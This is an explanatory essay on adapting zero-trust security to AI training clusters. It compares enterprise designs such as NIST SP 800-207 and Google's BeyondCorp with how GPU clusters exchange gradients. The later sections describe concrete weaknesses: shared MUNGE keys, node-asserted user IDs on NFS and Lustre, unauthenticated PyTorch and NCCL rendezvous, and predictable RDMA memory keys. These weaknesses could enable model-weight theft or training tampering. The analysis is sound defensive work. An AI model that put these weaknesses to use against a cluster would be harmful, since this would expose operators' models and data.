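# Adapting enterprise zero-trust architecture to AI training clusters

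## What zero trust is and how an AI training cluster works

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which network location does not grant access. A request from a desk at company headquarters goes through the same checks as a request from a hotel, and a written policy determines whether each is allowed. Companies and government agencies developed the approach for office staff, their laptops and the business applications they use.

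An AI training cluster is a large group of servers that work together on a single model, often for weeks. Each server holds several graphics processors (GPUs), and a private high-speed network connects the servers. Machines inside that network mostly accept one another's traffic without checking who sent it. Zero trust is meant to remove this implicit trust, which is security engineers' term for accepting a claim of identity or permission because of where it comes from.

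### The perimeter model and what replaced it

For decades organisations guarded their networks at the edge. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and anyone who had logged in behind it could reach a wide range of files and services. This perimeter model does little to contain a break-in. An attacker who has one employee's password, or has infected one laptop, can go from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) counts it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. Home working and cloud services made the problem worse, since an organisation that uses both no longer has a single edge to guard.

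"Zero Trust Architecture", better known as SP 800-207, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for the US government. The idea is older. The US Defense Department had a plan called "black core" that moved protection from the perimeter to individual transactions, and in 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterisation". John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the name zero trust, and Google rebuilt its staff access along these lines and called the result BeyondCorp.

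SP 800-207 defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request, granting only the privileges the task needs, on "a network viewed as compromised". The aim is to minimise uncertainty in those decisions, though SP 800-207 says that nobody can eliminate it. A zero trust architecture is one organisation's plan for applying these ideas to its own systems, workflows and policies. An organisation can follow the principles well or badly, but there is no specification to comply with.

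Zero trust moves security checkpoints closer to the things that need protection, so that the area behind each checkpoint is as small as possible. SP 800-207 calls this area an implicit trust zone. At an airport, for example, passengers go through a security checkpoint and then mix with crew and shop staff in the departure area without further screening. Everyone there has the level of trust that the last checkpoint gave them, and the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it.

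Seven tenets spell this out. In plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it runs. Traffic on the organisation's own network meets the same requirements as traffic from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session. Passing the check for one resource does not open another.
4. The decision follows a dynamic policy, which takes in the identity of the requester and the state of the requesting machine, and may also weigh behaviour, time and place.
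5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its machines. A laptop with a known flaw may get less access than a patched one, or none.
6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorisation (may they do it?) come before access, and both continue while access lasts.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present these as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach, and some of the wording is loose. The check before a session can have happened "sometime recently", and how often to repeat it depends on the organisation's policy, which weighs security against cost and availability. This looseness matters little in an office, where a repeated check takes an employee a few seconds, but on a cluster it may determine whether a design qualifies as zero trust.

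### One office request, step by step

SP 800-207 divides access control among three logical parts. The policy engine decides whether to allow an access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by sending commands and issuing session credentials. The engine and administrator together form the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the access and allows or blocks it as the decision point directs. Commands between these parts travel on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries application traffic, so an ordinary laptop cannot reach the policy engine directly.

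Suppose an employee in human resources opens the personnel database from a company laptop. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, which accompanies a set of worked laboratory examples, breaks such a request into numbered steps. Some work comes before them: the database has already proved its own identity, and the only way to reach it is through its enforcement point. Then:

1. The laptop sends the request to the enforcement point, along with the employee's identity and credentials.
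2. The enforcement point forwards these to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine gathers whatever else the policy calls for, such as the employee's role from the identity system, the laptop's patch level from the device-management system, or recent warnings about attacks.
4. The decision point returns its answer.
5. If the answer is yes, the enforcement point opens a session between laptop and database.

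The decision can still change after that. The enforcement point periodically requires the employee to authenticate again and requests fresh evidence about the laptop. The policy engine may also consider the employee's habits. In an example from Rose and colleagues, someone who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100, and the system raises an alert. An order to close the session early is called a revocation.

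This arrangement has two practical limits. Ideally the enforcement point would hold back every action until the decision point had evaluated it, but NIST concedes that the burden "may be too great", so in most cases the enforcement point keeps a set of rules and applies them itself. The enforcement point also cannot read encrypted traffic from the middle of a connection, so it has to sit next to one end or get a readable copy from somewhere else. Where neither is possible, SP 800-207 allows a gateway at the boundary of a group of machines, though this gives each machine weaker protection.

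### The four zones of a cluster

AI clusters descend from scientific supercomputers and have largely the same layout. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-223), the standard description of that layout, divides a supercomputer into four zones.

| Zone | What it contains | Who normally reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
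| Management | Scheduler, configuration servers, identity services, logs | Administrators, through extra controls |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes and the network that joins them | Jobs that the scheduler has started |
| Data storage | Shared file systems and archives | Running jobs, and users by way of the access zone |

The zones differ greatly in computing power. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster whose login node is a virtual machine with eight processor cores and no GPU, while each compute node has eight GPUs and two terabytes of main memory. Only the access zone faces outside networks. Unlike the compute nodes, it behaves much like a set of ordinary office servers, and Guo and colleagues note that general security tools work there.

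### Nodes, links and the fabric

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software maker Lablup, analyses the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster had 63 servers, called nodes, with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, for a total of 504 GPUs. Sixty nodes trained the model and three were spares.

GPUs in the same node exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes in each direction. GPUs in different nodes use the fabric, the cluster's high-speed network, which here is InfiniBand. According to *DMuon-2* (2026), a paper on training large models in parallel, each GPU usually has its own network card for this traffic. On Lablup's cluster each card carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so a GPU can send data about eighteen times faster within its node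 than to another node.

Fast GPU links can extend beyond a single server. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) contrasts its own eight-GPU nodes with systems in which a single NVLink domain connects 72 GPUs. In such a system, a security boundary around each server would cut across the fastest and busiest connections in the cluster.

Traffic on the fabric mostly uses remote direct memory access, or RDMA. On an ordinary network, arriving data goes to the operating system, which can apply firewall rules before passing it to a program. Once two machines have set up a connection, RDMA transfers bypass the operating system. A program places a work request in a queue, the network card reads or writes the other machine's memory directly, and the program checks a second queue to see when the transfer is complete. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective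 Communication Library* (2025) describes RDMA as the usual way for GPUs in different nodes to reach each other's memory.

Letting data bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, makes transfers faster, but Guo and colleagues point out that it also removes the protections the kernel provides. Until recently, a helper program on the node's main processor still had to start each transfer between nodes. *DMuon-2* reports that newer versions of NVIDIA's communication library let code on the GPU start a transfer itself. A security agent like those on office laptops would then find nothing to inspect on the main processor.

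### Collective operations

The GPUs need this bandwidth because they have to combine their results repeatedly during training. A training job runs as many parallel processes, usually one per GPU, and each process is called a rank. In the simplest arrangement, every rank holds a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the data. From that portion it computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. Each rank needs the sum of all the ranks' gradients before it can apply the corrections. An exchange in which all ranks take part is called a collective operation, and the one that gives every rank the sum is called AllReduce.

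One common method puts the N ranks in a ring. Each rank cuts its gradient, of M bytes, into N equal pieces. In the first half of the procedure the pieces travel round the ring and every rank adds its own numbers as they pass, so that after N − 1 steps each rank holds the finished sum of one piece. This half is a collective in its own right, ReduceScatter. The second half, AllGather, takes another N − 1 steps to pass the finished pieces round until everyone has them all. Each step moves M/N bytes, so each rank sends

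2 × (N − 1)/N × M

bytes in total, which is the figure for AllReduce in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). With 8 ranks and one gigabyte of gradients that comes to 1.75 gigabytes per rank. With 480 ranks it is still just under two. The method scales because a bigger job barely adds to what each GPU must send.

Large models often do not fit in one GPU, so the ranks divide the weights among themselves. Before computing a layer, the ranks run an AllGather to assemble its full weights, and afterwards a ReduceScatter gives each rank its share of the gradients. Solar Open was trained this way, with the model split across groups of ten nodes. This matters for security because the weights repeatedly cross the fabric, and every node in a group holds all of them, one layer at a time, during a single pass.

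A single training iteration typically makes hundreds of these collective calls, according to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026). Each call waits for its slowest member, so on the cluster that Lablup studied, one slow node could stall the entire job.

### One training job, from login to first checkpoint

A researcher begins at a login node, which authenticates her, preferably with a password and a second factor. She copies in her code and writes a short script specifying how many nodes she needs, which software to load and which program to run. She then submits the script to the scheduler, the software that assigns nodes to jobs. Slurm and Kubernetes are well-known examples, while Lablup uses its own.

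The job on Lablup's cluster needs 60 nodes. The scheduler allocates all 60 at once or keeps the request waiting, because a job with only some of its nodes would hang as soon as its processes, called ranks, tried to set up communication. Once the nodes are allocated, the scheduler starts the program on each of them on the user's behalf. This requires broad privileges, and Guo and colleagues list schedulers among the processes whose compromise can give an attacker higher privileges. The job now runs as 480 ranks, and the communication library detects the links between them and arranges them in rings or trees.

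The nodes then read training data from shared storage, along with the last saved state if the job is resuming. This took a median of 31 minutes across the 20 session starts that Lablup measured. Once each node holds about 200 gigabytes in its own memory, the storage network carries almost no traffic and the GPUs run at over 99 per cent utilisation. Storage and management each have their own network so that neither interferes with the collectives.

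About two and a quarter hours into training, the GPUs pause briefly for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state that lets the job restart after a failure. Each node copies its share from GPU memory into a buffer in main memory, then writes it to shared storage. Each node writes about 20 gigabytes, and the whole cluster writes about 1.3 terabytes. Lablup estimates that this write takes 18 seconds.

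Ordinarily, the system checks the researcher's identity when she logs in and submits the job, and again, through file permissions, when her program opens files. In between, the program runs thousands of collective operations without a comparable check on each one.

### What there is to steal or spoil

The weights are the most obvious target for theft, since anyone who has them can run the model without its owner. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 102-billion-parameter model take up about 204 gigabytes, so most of a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint is training state that a thief wouldn't need. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed could transfer the weights in under three minutes. There is also more than one copy to steal. Lablup counted 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, during which stored data grew by roughly 510 terabytes, mostly from checkpoints.

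Training data may be confidential too, or subject to privacy law. The integrity of the run also matters, because someone who alters the data, code or gradients can change what the model learns. AllReduce spreads the change, because a false number from one rank goes into the sum that every rank applies. Supercomputer security guidance has begun to take AI into account. When NIST announced the draft of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, it gave safeguarding AI models as one reason for securing these systems. The final version from NIST (2026) adapts 60 general security controls to them.

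### Three adversaries

How much a safeguard is worth depends on who is attacking. Three cases cover most of the ground.

**A thief with a valid login** has a researcher's password and second factor, or has taken over an open session, so every identity check succeeds. Zero trust can still limit the thief to what that researcher may reach, and Rose and colleagues expect a policy engine that considers past behaviour to notice unusual requests. But they also acknowledge that the thief can still use the account's normal permissions. The thief could therefore read the checkpoint directory if the researcher has access to it.

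**An intruder with full control of one node** has the rights of "root", the all-powerful account on a Linux machine, perhaps gained through a flaw in software that a job brought with it. This can be far worse on a cluster than on an office network, where it would compromise one laptop. Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may, depending on configuration, amount to root on all systems in the cluster. They add that each node's operating system enforces most of the access rules for shared files, and the intruder now controls the operating system on this node. The node also continues to receive model weights through the collectives.

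One defence against this intruder is attestation, signed evidence from hardware about which firmware and software a machine is running. As the machine starts, a chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip. Another machine compares the list with approved values. Attestation is good at detecting a replaced operating system or tampered firmware, but it is much less effective against someone who breaks into approved software after it has started, because the fingerprints taken at start-up still match.

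**A malicious administrator** is the hardest of the three because the job includes legitimate power over the safeguards. Anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules can approve their own access. Rose and colleagues propose logging and auditing every change, which helps catch the culprit but may come too late to protect the weights. On a cluster, administrators can also restart nodes remotely and install a different operating system. Some administrators may not work for the model's owner. For example, five companies jointly operated the cluster that trained Solar Open.

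Encryption offers some protection even here. An encrypted checkpoint is useless without its key, a short secret number, so organisations can guard the key instead of terabytes of data. They usually keep keys in a key management service, which releases them only to authorised requesters. Guo and colleagues observe that a single key for a whole file system does not separate users from one another, whereas separate keys for each user or group can keep out even the system's administrators. This protection lasts only while the data stays encrypted. In most of today's clusters, the GPUs compute on unencrypted weights, so some node has to receive the key when the job starts, and an administrator who controls that node may again be able to reach them.

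## What enterprise zero trust assumes that a training job does not provide

Google's BeyondCorp is one of the best-documented zero trust systems for office work. A series of articles by Google engineers, begun in 2014, describes it in enough detail to show what the design needs from the people, machines and programs that use it. A training job provides only some of these things.

### How BeyondCorp works

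*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) announced that Google was giving up the perimeter model by removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Google then had to check each request without relying on the network it came from.

The checks start with an inventory of machines. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), the second article in the series, describes an inventory that combines data from more than 15 sources and takes in about three million changes a day. Each laptop holds a certificate, which is a signed digital file that identifies it, and a matching private key. If the key is stored in a security chip, a thief cannot copy it to another machine. Google uses the certificate to find the laptop's record in the inventory, and the certificate alone does not grant access.

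A program called the Trust Inferer reads the record and puts the device in a trust tier. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and records that agree with one another. Every application has a minimum tier, so a laptop that lacks minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose some business applications. A laptop that lacks a critical patch may be limited to the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop can lose all access.

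Requests go to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the company's internal applications. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, explain what happens there:

1. The proxy identifies the laptop by its certificate and the employee by her login with Google's identity service.
2. It asks a central Access Control Engine whether the policy allows this person, on this device, to use this application.
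3. If the answer is yes, the proxy removes her credential from the request, so that the application cannot reuse it, and forwards the rest. The proxy and the application have already authenticated each other.
4. If the answer is no, she sees a page that refuses access.
5. The proxy logs the request and the reasons for the decision.

In NIST's terms, the engine is the policy decision point and the proxy is the enforcement point. This arrangement also lets Google tighten access quickly. Osborn and colleagues report that a change in a device's state typically takes effect in less than a second. Cittadini and colleagues recall that when Google learned of a flaw in plug-ins that came with Chrome, a new rule sent everyone with an old version to update instructions and covered the whole company within 30 minutes.

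Six features of office work make enterprise zero trust practical: a person behind each request, a managed device, traffic that a proxy can read, short sessions, tolerance of small delays, and applications that keep working when a request is denied.

### One rank writes to another

In a training job, by contrast, a rank routinely has to write a piece of its gradient into the GPU memory of its ring neighbour on another node. When the job started, the two ranks' programs set up a connection, and the receiving program opened part of its memory and gave the sender a key to it. The sender's network card can now write there by RDMA. The receiving card checks the key on each write, but this proves only that the sender has the key.

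When a training job fails an access check, nobody is present to respond. An employee at a laptop can log in again, read an explanation or install a patch, and Google designed BeyondCorp with that in mind. *BeyondCorp 5* (2017), an article on the employee's experience, lists as a goal that users should know how to proceed when something goes wrong and where to get help. A rank in a training job can do none of this. If the researcher who started the job is asleep, a login prompt would leave 480 GPUs idle until morning.

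Zero trust does not require a human user, though. Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that may request access, and Google's proxy can switch off user authentication, for example when a management program fetches security updates. On a cluster, the natural substitute is a job identity that the scheduler issues after checking the researcher. This preserves the link between the job and its owner but does not later check that she is still there and still wants the access. Google repeats that check more often on devices with access to more sensitive data.

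The assumption that devices are managed carries over best to a training cluster. An organisation controls the nodes of its own cluster more tightly than its employees' laptops, because the nodes are nearly identical and stay on site. The scheduler can exclude an unpatched node before a job starts. Rose and colleagues add that a subject's credentials are not enough to authenticate a device, so the node needs its own identity in addition to the job's.

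Keeping device records accurate will still take work. At Google, repairs often caused errors because technicians moved parts from one machine to another, which mixed up the machines' inventory records. Osborn and colleagues mention single records that contained data on two devices, which staff might have to separate by physically checking serial numbers. Cluster operators also replace failed GPUs and network cards, so they can expect the same problem.

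BeyondCorp's graded tiers are harder to use in a training job, because a node is either in the job and receives model weights, or out of it.

### Traffic that a proxy cannot read

Google's proxy works because most office applications use HTTP, the protocol of the web, in which a request specifies a page and what to do with it. Other protocols needed workarounds, so Google's engineers wrapped SSH, the usual tool for typing commands on a remote machine, inside web traffic so that the proxy could apply its rules.

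RDMA breaks the assumption that a proxy can intercept traffic, because RDMA writes bypass the software where the proxy would sit. Wrapping them in web requests would bring back the software processing that RDMA is designed to avoid.

A network device that could inspect every write would solve only part of the problem. An enterprise access rule can allow someone to read personnel records but not change them, whereas a write between ranks contains little more than an address, a length and a block of numbers. The device could stop an outsider by checking that the sender and receiver belong to the same job and that the data goes to the right region of memory. It would be much less able to detect a false gradient from a rank in the job, because a tampered block of numbers can look just like a correct one.

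The access proxy also gives Google a log of every request. Cittadini and colleagues list this among its main benefits, since investigators can use the log to reconstruct who reached what. Writes between ranks in a training cluster don't pass through a proxy, so the cluster has no ready-made place to log them.

### Delay and refusal

Users don't notice when a web page waits a few milliseconds for a policy decision, but the same wait at each step of the ring from the previous section would greatly slow a training job. With 480 ranks and one gigabyte of gradients, each piece is about two megabytes, which a network card sending 50 gigabytes per second can send in about 42 microseconds. A full AllReduce takes 2 × 479 = 958 steps, or roughly 40 milliseconds. If each step first had to wait one millisecond for a decision, the operation would take about a second, which is 25 times as long. Communication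 libraries can reduce the number of steps by arranging the ranks in a tree. That would shorten the delay, but it would still occur in each of the hundreds of collective calls in a training iteration.

Wrong refusals are worse than delays. In each AllReduce on this ring, the ranks make 480 × 958 writes, about 460,000. A policy system that wrongly refused only one request in a million would block a legitimate write in roughly every second AllReduce. An employee who is wrongly refused access can try again or call the help desk, but on a cluster, one blocked write stalls the whole job until a person or an automated system restarts it from a checkpoint.

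These numbers rule out a fresh decision for each write, but not one for each connection. A ring of 480 ranks has 480 connections, so at the same error rate, a wrong refusal would spoil about one job start in 2,000. A millisecond's delay at the start of a run that lasts weeks is negligible.

Google reached the same compromise for its remote desktop software, which is very sensitive to delay. An authorisation server behind the proxy checks the employee when the session begins and helps the employee's computer and the remote one share a secret. Cittadini and colleagues note that the detour through the proxy then delays the user only once per session. Two ranks could get permission in the same way before they exchange memory keys.

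The drawback of checking access only when a connection opens is that one decision covers everything until the connection closes. BeyondCorp compensates with short sessions, and credentials expire sooner for devices that can reach more sensitive data. Ranks in a training job normally keep their connections open until the job ends, so any later check needs a trigger other than a new request.

Even in offices, traffic that needed high bandwidth or low latency was among the last to move to zero trust. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes the cases left over after Google had moved most of its staff. Proxies could slow down teams with strict bandwidth or latency requirements, especially when the nearest proxy was far away. Google let some SSH connections bypass the checks because they depended on high bandwidth, and this exception lasted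 much longer than the engineers had expected before they closed it with a special SSH proxy. The article also warns that systems come to depend on broad network access wherever it exists, and some of Google's applications had only "accidentally worked" because of it. Software for training clusters has also been developed on networks with broad access.

Supercomputing centres have been discussing the problem for several years. *Implementing Zero Trust on HPC* (Indiviglio, Bewtra and colleagues), the outline of a session at a 2023 supercomputing conference, warned that zero trust might change how people design applications as well as networks. *Zero Trust in HPC Centers* (Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee), the outline for the 2025 session, still listed as an open question how to authorise each request in MPI jobs without an unacceptable loss of performance. MPI is the standard way for the processes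 of a scientific program to exchange messages, including in collective operations, so this is essentially the same problem as authorising gradient exchanges in a training job.

### From people to services

BeyondProd is Google's extension of zero trust to the programs in its data centres, which constantly make requests of one another. According to Google's description, last updated in May 2024, it replaces trust in a user's laptop with trust in the identity of the program, the origin of its code and the integrity of the machine that runs it. The programs are microservices, small pieces of an application that each do one task. They communicate by remote procedure call, in which one program asks another, often on a different machine, to perform a function and return the result.

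A system called ALTS protects these calls. *Application Layer Transport Security* (Ghali, Stubblefield et al., 2017) reports that Google's services made on the order of ten billion of them per second. Each program gets its identity from Borg, the scheduler that inspired Kubernetes. When an engineer asks Borg to run a program under a particular identity, Borg checks that the engineer may use it, picks a machine, and delivers the program's certificate and private key over a protected channel. Borg issues new certificates to all running programs about every two days. When two services connect, each verifies the other's certificate (mutual authentication), and the receiving service can then decide what the caller may do.

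Much of this would suit a training cluster, whose scheduler also knows who submitted each job and where it runs. The scheduler could give every rank a certificate for its job, and two ranks could authenticate each other before either opens its memory. A process from someone else's job would then fail to connect, even from inside the fabric. The machine check also carries over. Under BeyondProd, a machine can decrypt its own credential only after it has started up with approved software, and it cannot host services without that credential.

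ALTS does not repeat the full authentication for every call either. The opening exchange takes a lot of computation, so Google keeps the connection open afterwards and protects the messages that follow. In a blog post, Google (2017) explained that this protection always included integrity checks to reveal tampering, but that encryption was optional until traffic left a physical boundary under Google's control. Location therefore still helped determine whether traffic was encrypted, even though it no longer determined who could connect. Cluster operators face a similar choice when they decide whether they can accept the overhead of encryption inside the fabric.

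BeyondProd also keeps the user's identity separate from the program's. When a user opens her data through a Google application, the application receives a short-lived ticket identifying her and sends it to the storage service with its own identity. The service checks that the application may call it and that the user may see the data. A training job's requests to shared storage could likewise carry separate identities for the job and the researcher, so that a stolen job certificate would not be enough to read her checkpoints. The short-lived ticket would need renewal during a long run.

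The rule on code is less convenient for researchers. Before deployment, Google checks for evidence that a second engineer reviewed each change and that a trusted system built the program. On a training cluster, these checks would make it harder for someone who stole a researcher's password to run their own code. They would also require a colleague's approval before every experiment, however small, which may be reasonable for one large training run but impractical for hundreds of short trials.

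*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published by NIST as SP 800-207A, gives similar general guidance. It recommends five checks while an application runs: that the connection between two services is encrypted, that each service is authenticated, that policy allows the call, that the user who triggered the request is authenticated, and that this user may use the data. A sidecar, a small proxy that runs beside each service and handles all its traffic, can perform most of these checks without changes to the service.

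Like Google, SP 800-207A compromises on how often services authenticate. Ideally they would do so at each request, but that would slow responses too much, so SP 800-207A accepts a check at each new connection and limits how long a connection may last, in some configurations to 15 to 30 minutes. This removes the worst of the delay on a cluster. But programs must regularly drop their connections and reconnect, and a training job would have to do this across all its ranks without losing its place.

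Sidecars cannot enforce policy on RDMA traffic. Chandramouli and Butcher require that traffic cannot bypass the enforcement point, but RDMA writes between GPUs bypass the sidecar by design. An organisation could install sidecars throughout a cluster and correctly report that all its services authenticate one another, while gradients and weights moved between GPUs without passing through any sidecar.

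Both designs also expect services to be small and replaceable. Google starts several billion containers (packaged copies of programs) a week, and a load balancer can shift traffic from an old copy to a new one without the user noticing. Chandramouli and Butcher list retries and timeouts among the platform's standard functions. In a training job, no other copy can take over from a rank that holds its own share of the weights, and its neighbours wait for data from that rank specifically. SP 800-207A also assumes that user actions trigger all requests, but the only user action behind a gradient may be a job submission three weeks earlier.

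Service identity cannot show whether an attacker has hijacked an authenticated process, and no change of protocol would fix this. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate supercomputers, observes that a correctly authenticated agent may still act outside its task once an attacker has hijacked it. Similarly, an intruder with full control of a rank's node can use the rank's certificate, and the other ranks will accept the connection.

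### The seven tenets on a cluster

How well a tenet transfers depends on where in the cluster it is applied. Office methods mostly fit logging in and submitting a job, which resemble office work. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer where researchers need a signed, time-limited certificate to reach a login node. The paper also observes that supercomputers typically rely on a trusted network domain, where programs run at close to the hardware's full speed. The last column of the table covers traffic inside that domain.

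| Tenet | Logins and job submission | Writes between ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat all data and computing services as resources | Directly | Directly: GPU memory goes on the list |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it runs | Directly | Altered: ranks authenticate when they connect, and protection of the data itself falls to hardware |
| 3. Grant access to one resource for one session | Directly | Altered: the session is the job, or a long stretch of it |
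| 4. Decide by dynamic policy | Directly | Altered at connection, when the policy can weigh the job's identity and the node's state; no clear counterpart for a single write |
| 5. Monitor the condition of all machines | Directly | Altered: a node is fit for the job or unfit, with no middle tier |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access and throughout it | Directly | Altered before access; no clear counterpart afterwards to a user who can log in again |
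| 7. Collect information and use it to improve the policy | Directly | Altered: job records and traffic totals replace a log of each request |

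## Where cluster software trusts without checking

Much of the software on a training cluster was written for a private network where every machine belongs to the same organisation. Many components still accept requests only because they come from inside that network, which largely determines how much an intruder gains by compromising one node.

### What counts as implicit trust

Suppose a storage server receives a request to read a checkpoint on behalf of user 1047. Implicit trust means the server grants the request because it came over the cluster's own network, without evidence that user 1047 made or authorized it.

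The server may instead verify the client's identity when a connection opens, then accept further requests on that connection without checking again. This trust rests on evidence, but the evidence gets older the longer the connection lasts.

Physical isolation can also justify some trust. If the storage network has no route to any other network, and somebody has checked the cables and switch settings, it is reasonable to assume that requests come from cluster nodes. But isolation does not show which user is behind a request, or whether an intruder already controls the node that sent it. And if an engineer later connects a web portal to the storage network, the server will go on accepting requests as before, but its trust will be implicit because the isolation that justified it is gone.

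### The scheduler's shared secret

Slurm must identify the user behind each command because it runs programs on other machines as that user. On many clusters it relies on MUNGE, an authentication service that runs on every node. When a researcher submits a job, MUNGE on her login node puts her user and group IDs into a short-lived credential and encrypts it with a secret key. MUNGE on Slurm's central server decrypts the credential with the same key, and Slurm accepts the IDs inside.

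This is better than trusting the network, since a laptop without the key cannot produce a valid credential. But every machine in the cluster has the same key, so anyone with root on one node can read it and issue a credential for any user. This is one reason root on a single node may amount to root on the whole cluster, as Guo and colleagues warned. Slurm's *Authentication Plugins* describes a built-in replacement for MUNGE, available since version 23.11, but the replacement also requires all hosts to share a key. Slurm's documentation for version 25.11 lists the same requirement.

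A flaw in MUNGE made the problem urgent in 2026, because an attacker who exploited it might obtain the key. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, told sites to treat the flaw like one that gives an ordinary user root. Slurm's built-in replacement for MUNGE did not have the flaw, but SchedMD advised against switching to it as a quick fix, because a site cannot safely change Slurm's authentication method while jobs are running. A site partway through a long training run would have had to stop the run to switch.

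### File servers and user numbers

Clusters commonly keep home directories on a network file system such as NFS. In NFS's traditional mode, the requesting node's operating system attaches the user's numeric ID to each request, and the file server applies that user's permissions. The server cannot independently verify that the ID is correct.

NFS servers usually give almost no rights to requests from user ID 0, which is root. This prevents root on a node from acting as root on the server. However, root on the node can still send requests under another user's ID, so a hostile node can read and change any ordinary user's files in the directories that the server shares with it.

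Lustre, a file system that spreads large files over many storage servers, also relies on the node to identify the user by default. The consequences can be worse because supercomputers often use Lustre for their largest files, which on a training cluster are datasets and checkpoints. A hostile node could read the weights of a model trained entirely on other nodes.

Both file systems can use Kerberos instead. A user logs in to a central Kerberos service and receives a ticket, a time-limited proof of identity that the file server can verify. A node can then no longer act for a user who has never sent it a ticket, but it can still act for users whose jobs it is running, because root can read those jobs' tickets.

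Kerberos fits poorly with long jobs because tickets typically last for hours and a training run lasts for weeks. Some service has to keep renewing the researcher's ticket and sending it to all her nodes, and if renewal fails, the job may be unable to write its next checkpoint. Lustre also lets administrators limit each group of nodes to certain directories, which is simpler. This does not identify the user who sent a request, but it stops one project's nodes from reaching another project's checkpoints.

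### SSH between nodes

Some programs start their processes on other nodes through SSH. Entering a password for every node would be impractical, so sites commonly let users move between nodes without one. A user may keep an SSH key without a passphrase in her home directory, which all the nodes share. Alternatively, the nodes may use host-based authentication, in which the receiving node verifies the sending node's identity and then accepts the username it supplies.

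In both arrangements, the evidence is only as trustworthy as the node that supplies it. An intruder with root can read the private keys in any home directory within reach and use the node's host key to authenticate as other users. Some of the private keys may also give access to machines elsewhere. In 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to get into several European supercomputing centres.

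### How ranks find one another

Once a job has its nodes, its processes have to locate one another. The MPI standard defines how processes exchange messages but gives them no way to authenticate one another, so an MPI job depends on the scheduler or SSH to have started the right processes.

In NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, one rank creates an identifier that contains its network address and a random number. The other ranks receive this identifier through a separate channel, connect to the address, and exchange the details they need for RDMA. The random number helps prevent ranks from joining the wrong job by accident, but NCCL does not otherwise check who is connecting. It also does not encrypt the gradients and weights that follow.

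That other channel is often PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models. Its distributed package includes a small shared directory where ranks leave addresses and identifiers for one another, and functions that let one process run code on another. PyTorch's security policy restricts the package to internal communication. It says that, for performance reasons, the components have no authorisation protocol and do not encrypt their messages. They accept connections from any machine and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". According to the policy, anyone with network access can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

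A hostile node that belongs to the job already receives the job's data by design. The policy's last point is more serious because it also applies to nodes outside the job. On a network that does not separate jobs, a node running one team's small experiment could take over another team's training run.

Other software makes the same assumption. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running finished models, repeats the main points of PyTorch's warning and recommends an isolated network with firewall rules. The people who track software flaws often accept the assumption too. In *CVE-2024-48063*, Debian, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, marked a reported way to run code through PyTorch's distributed package as unimportant. It called the report a "non issue" because PyTorch's developers had documented the feature as internal only. An administrator who installs every urgent security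 update will therefore still have a cluster that runs unauthenticated code.

### The keys that guard memory

RDMA does check that each read or write carries a memory key. The network card generates this key as a 32-bit number, so there are about 4.3 billion possible values. If cards chose keys at random, guessing one would take a long time.

*ReDMArk*, a 2021 study by Benjamin Rothenberger and colleagues at ETH Zurich, tested how well this protection worked. It found that network cards issued keys in a predictable pattern, so an attacker did not have to try billions of values. RDMA packets also carried no cryptographic proof of who had sent them. The researchers showed that attackers could insert forged packets into other machines' connections, access memory without authorisation, and disrupt service.

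The cards in the study are now several generations old, and newer ones may issue keys differently. But the protocol itself provides no proof of who the sender is, and better random numbers would not change that. One of the remedies the study proposed is an existing RDMA feature that ties a key to a single connection, so a copied key is useless on any other.

A node that belongs to the job has no need to guess. Its neighbours sent it their keys when the job started.

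### The case for trusting the network

The designers of this software had good reasons for leaving checks out. PyTorch's developers cite speed. That is a strong reason not to check each write in a collective operation, but a weak reason not to check each connection, since a job normally opens each connection only once.

A shared MUNGE key is simple to run because an administrator can copy it to every node and then give it little further attention. Separate certificates for each node need a service to issue them, a way to renew them and someone to notice when renewal fails. If one certificate expires at the wrong moment, hundreds of GPUs stop. For a site with a small staff, a shared key that works may be safer than a certificate system that nobody fully understands.

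The third reason is the users. National supercomputing centres approve projects, give accounts to named people and can expel anyone who abuses their account. These people use the centres to run their own code on many machines, so a program that runs whatever they send is working as intended.

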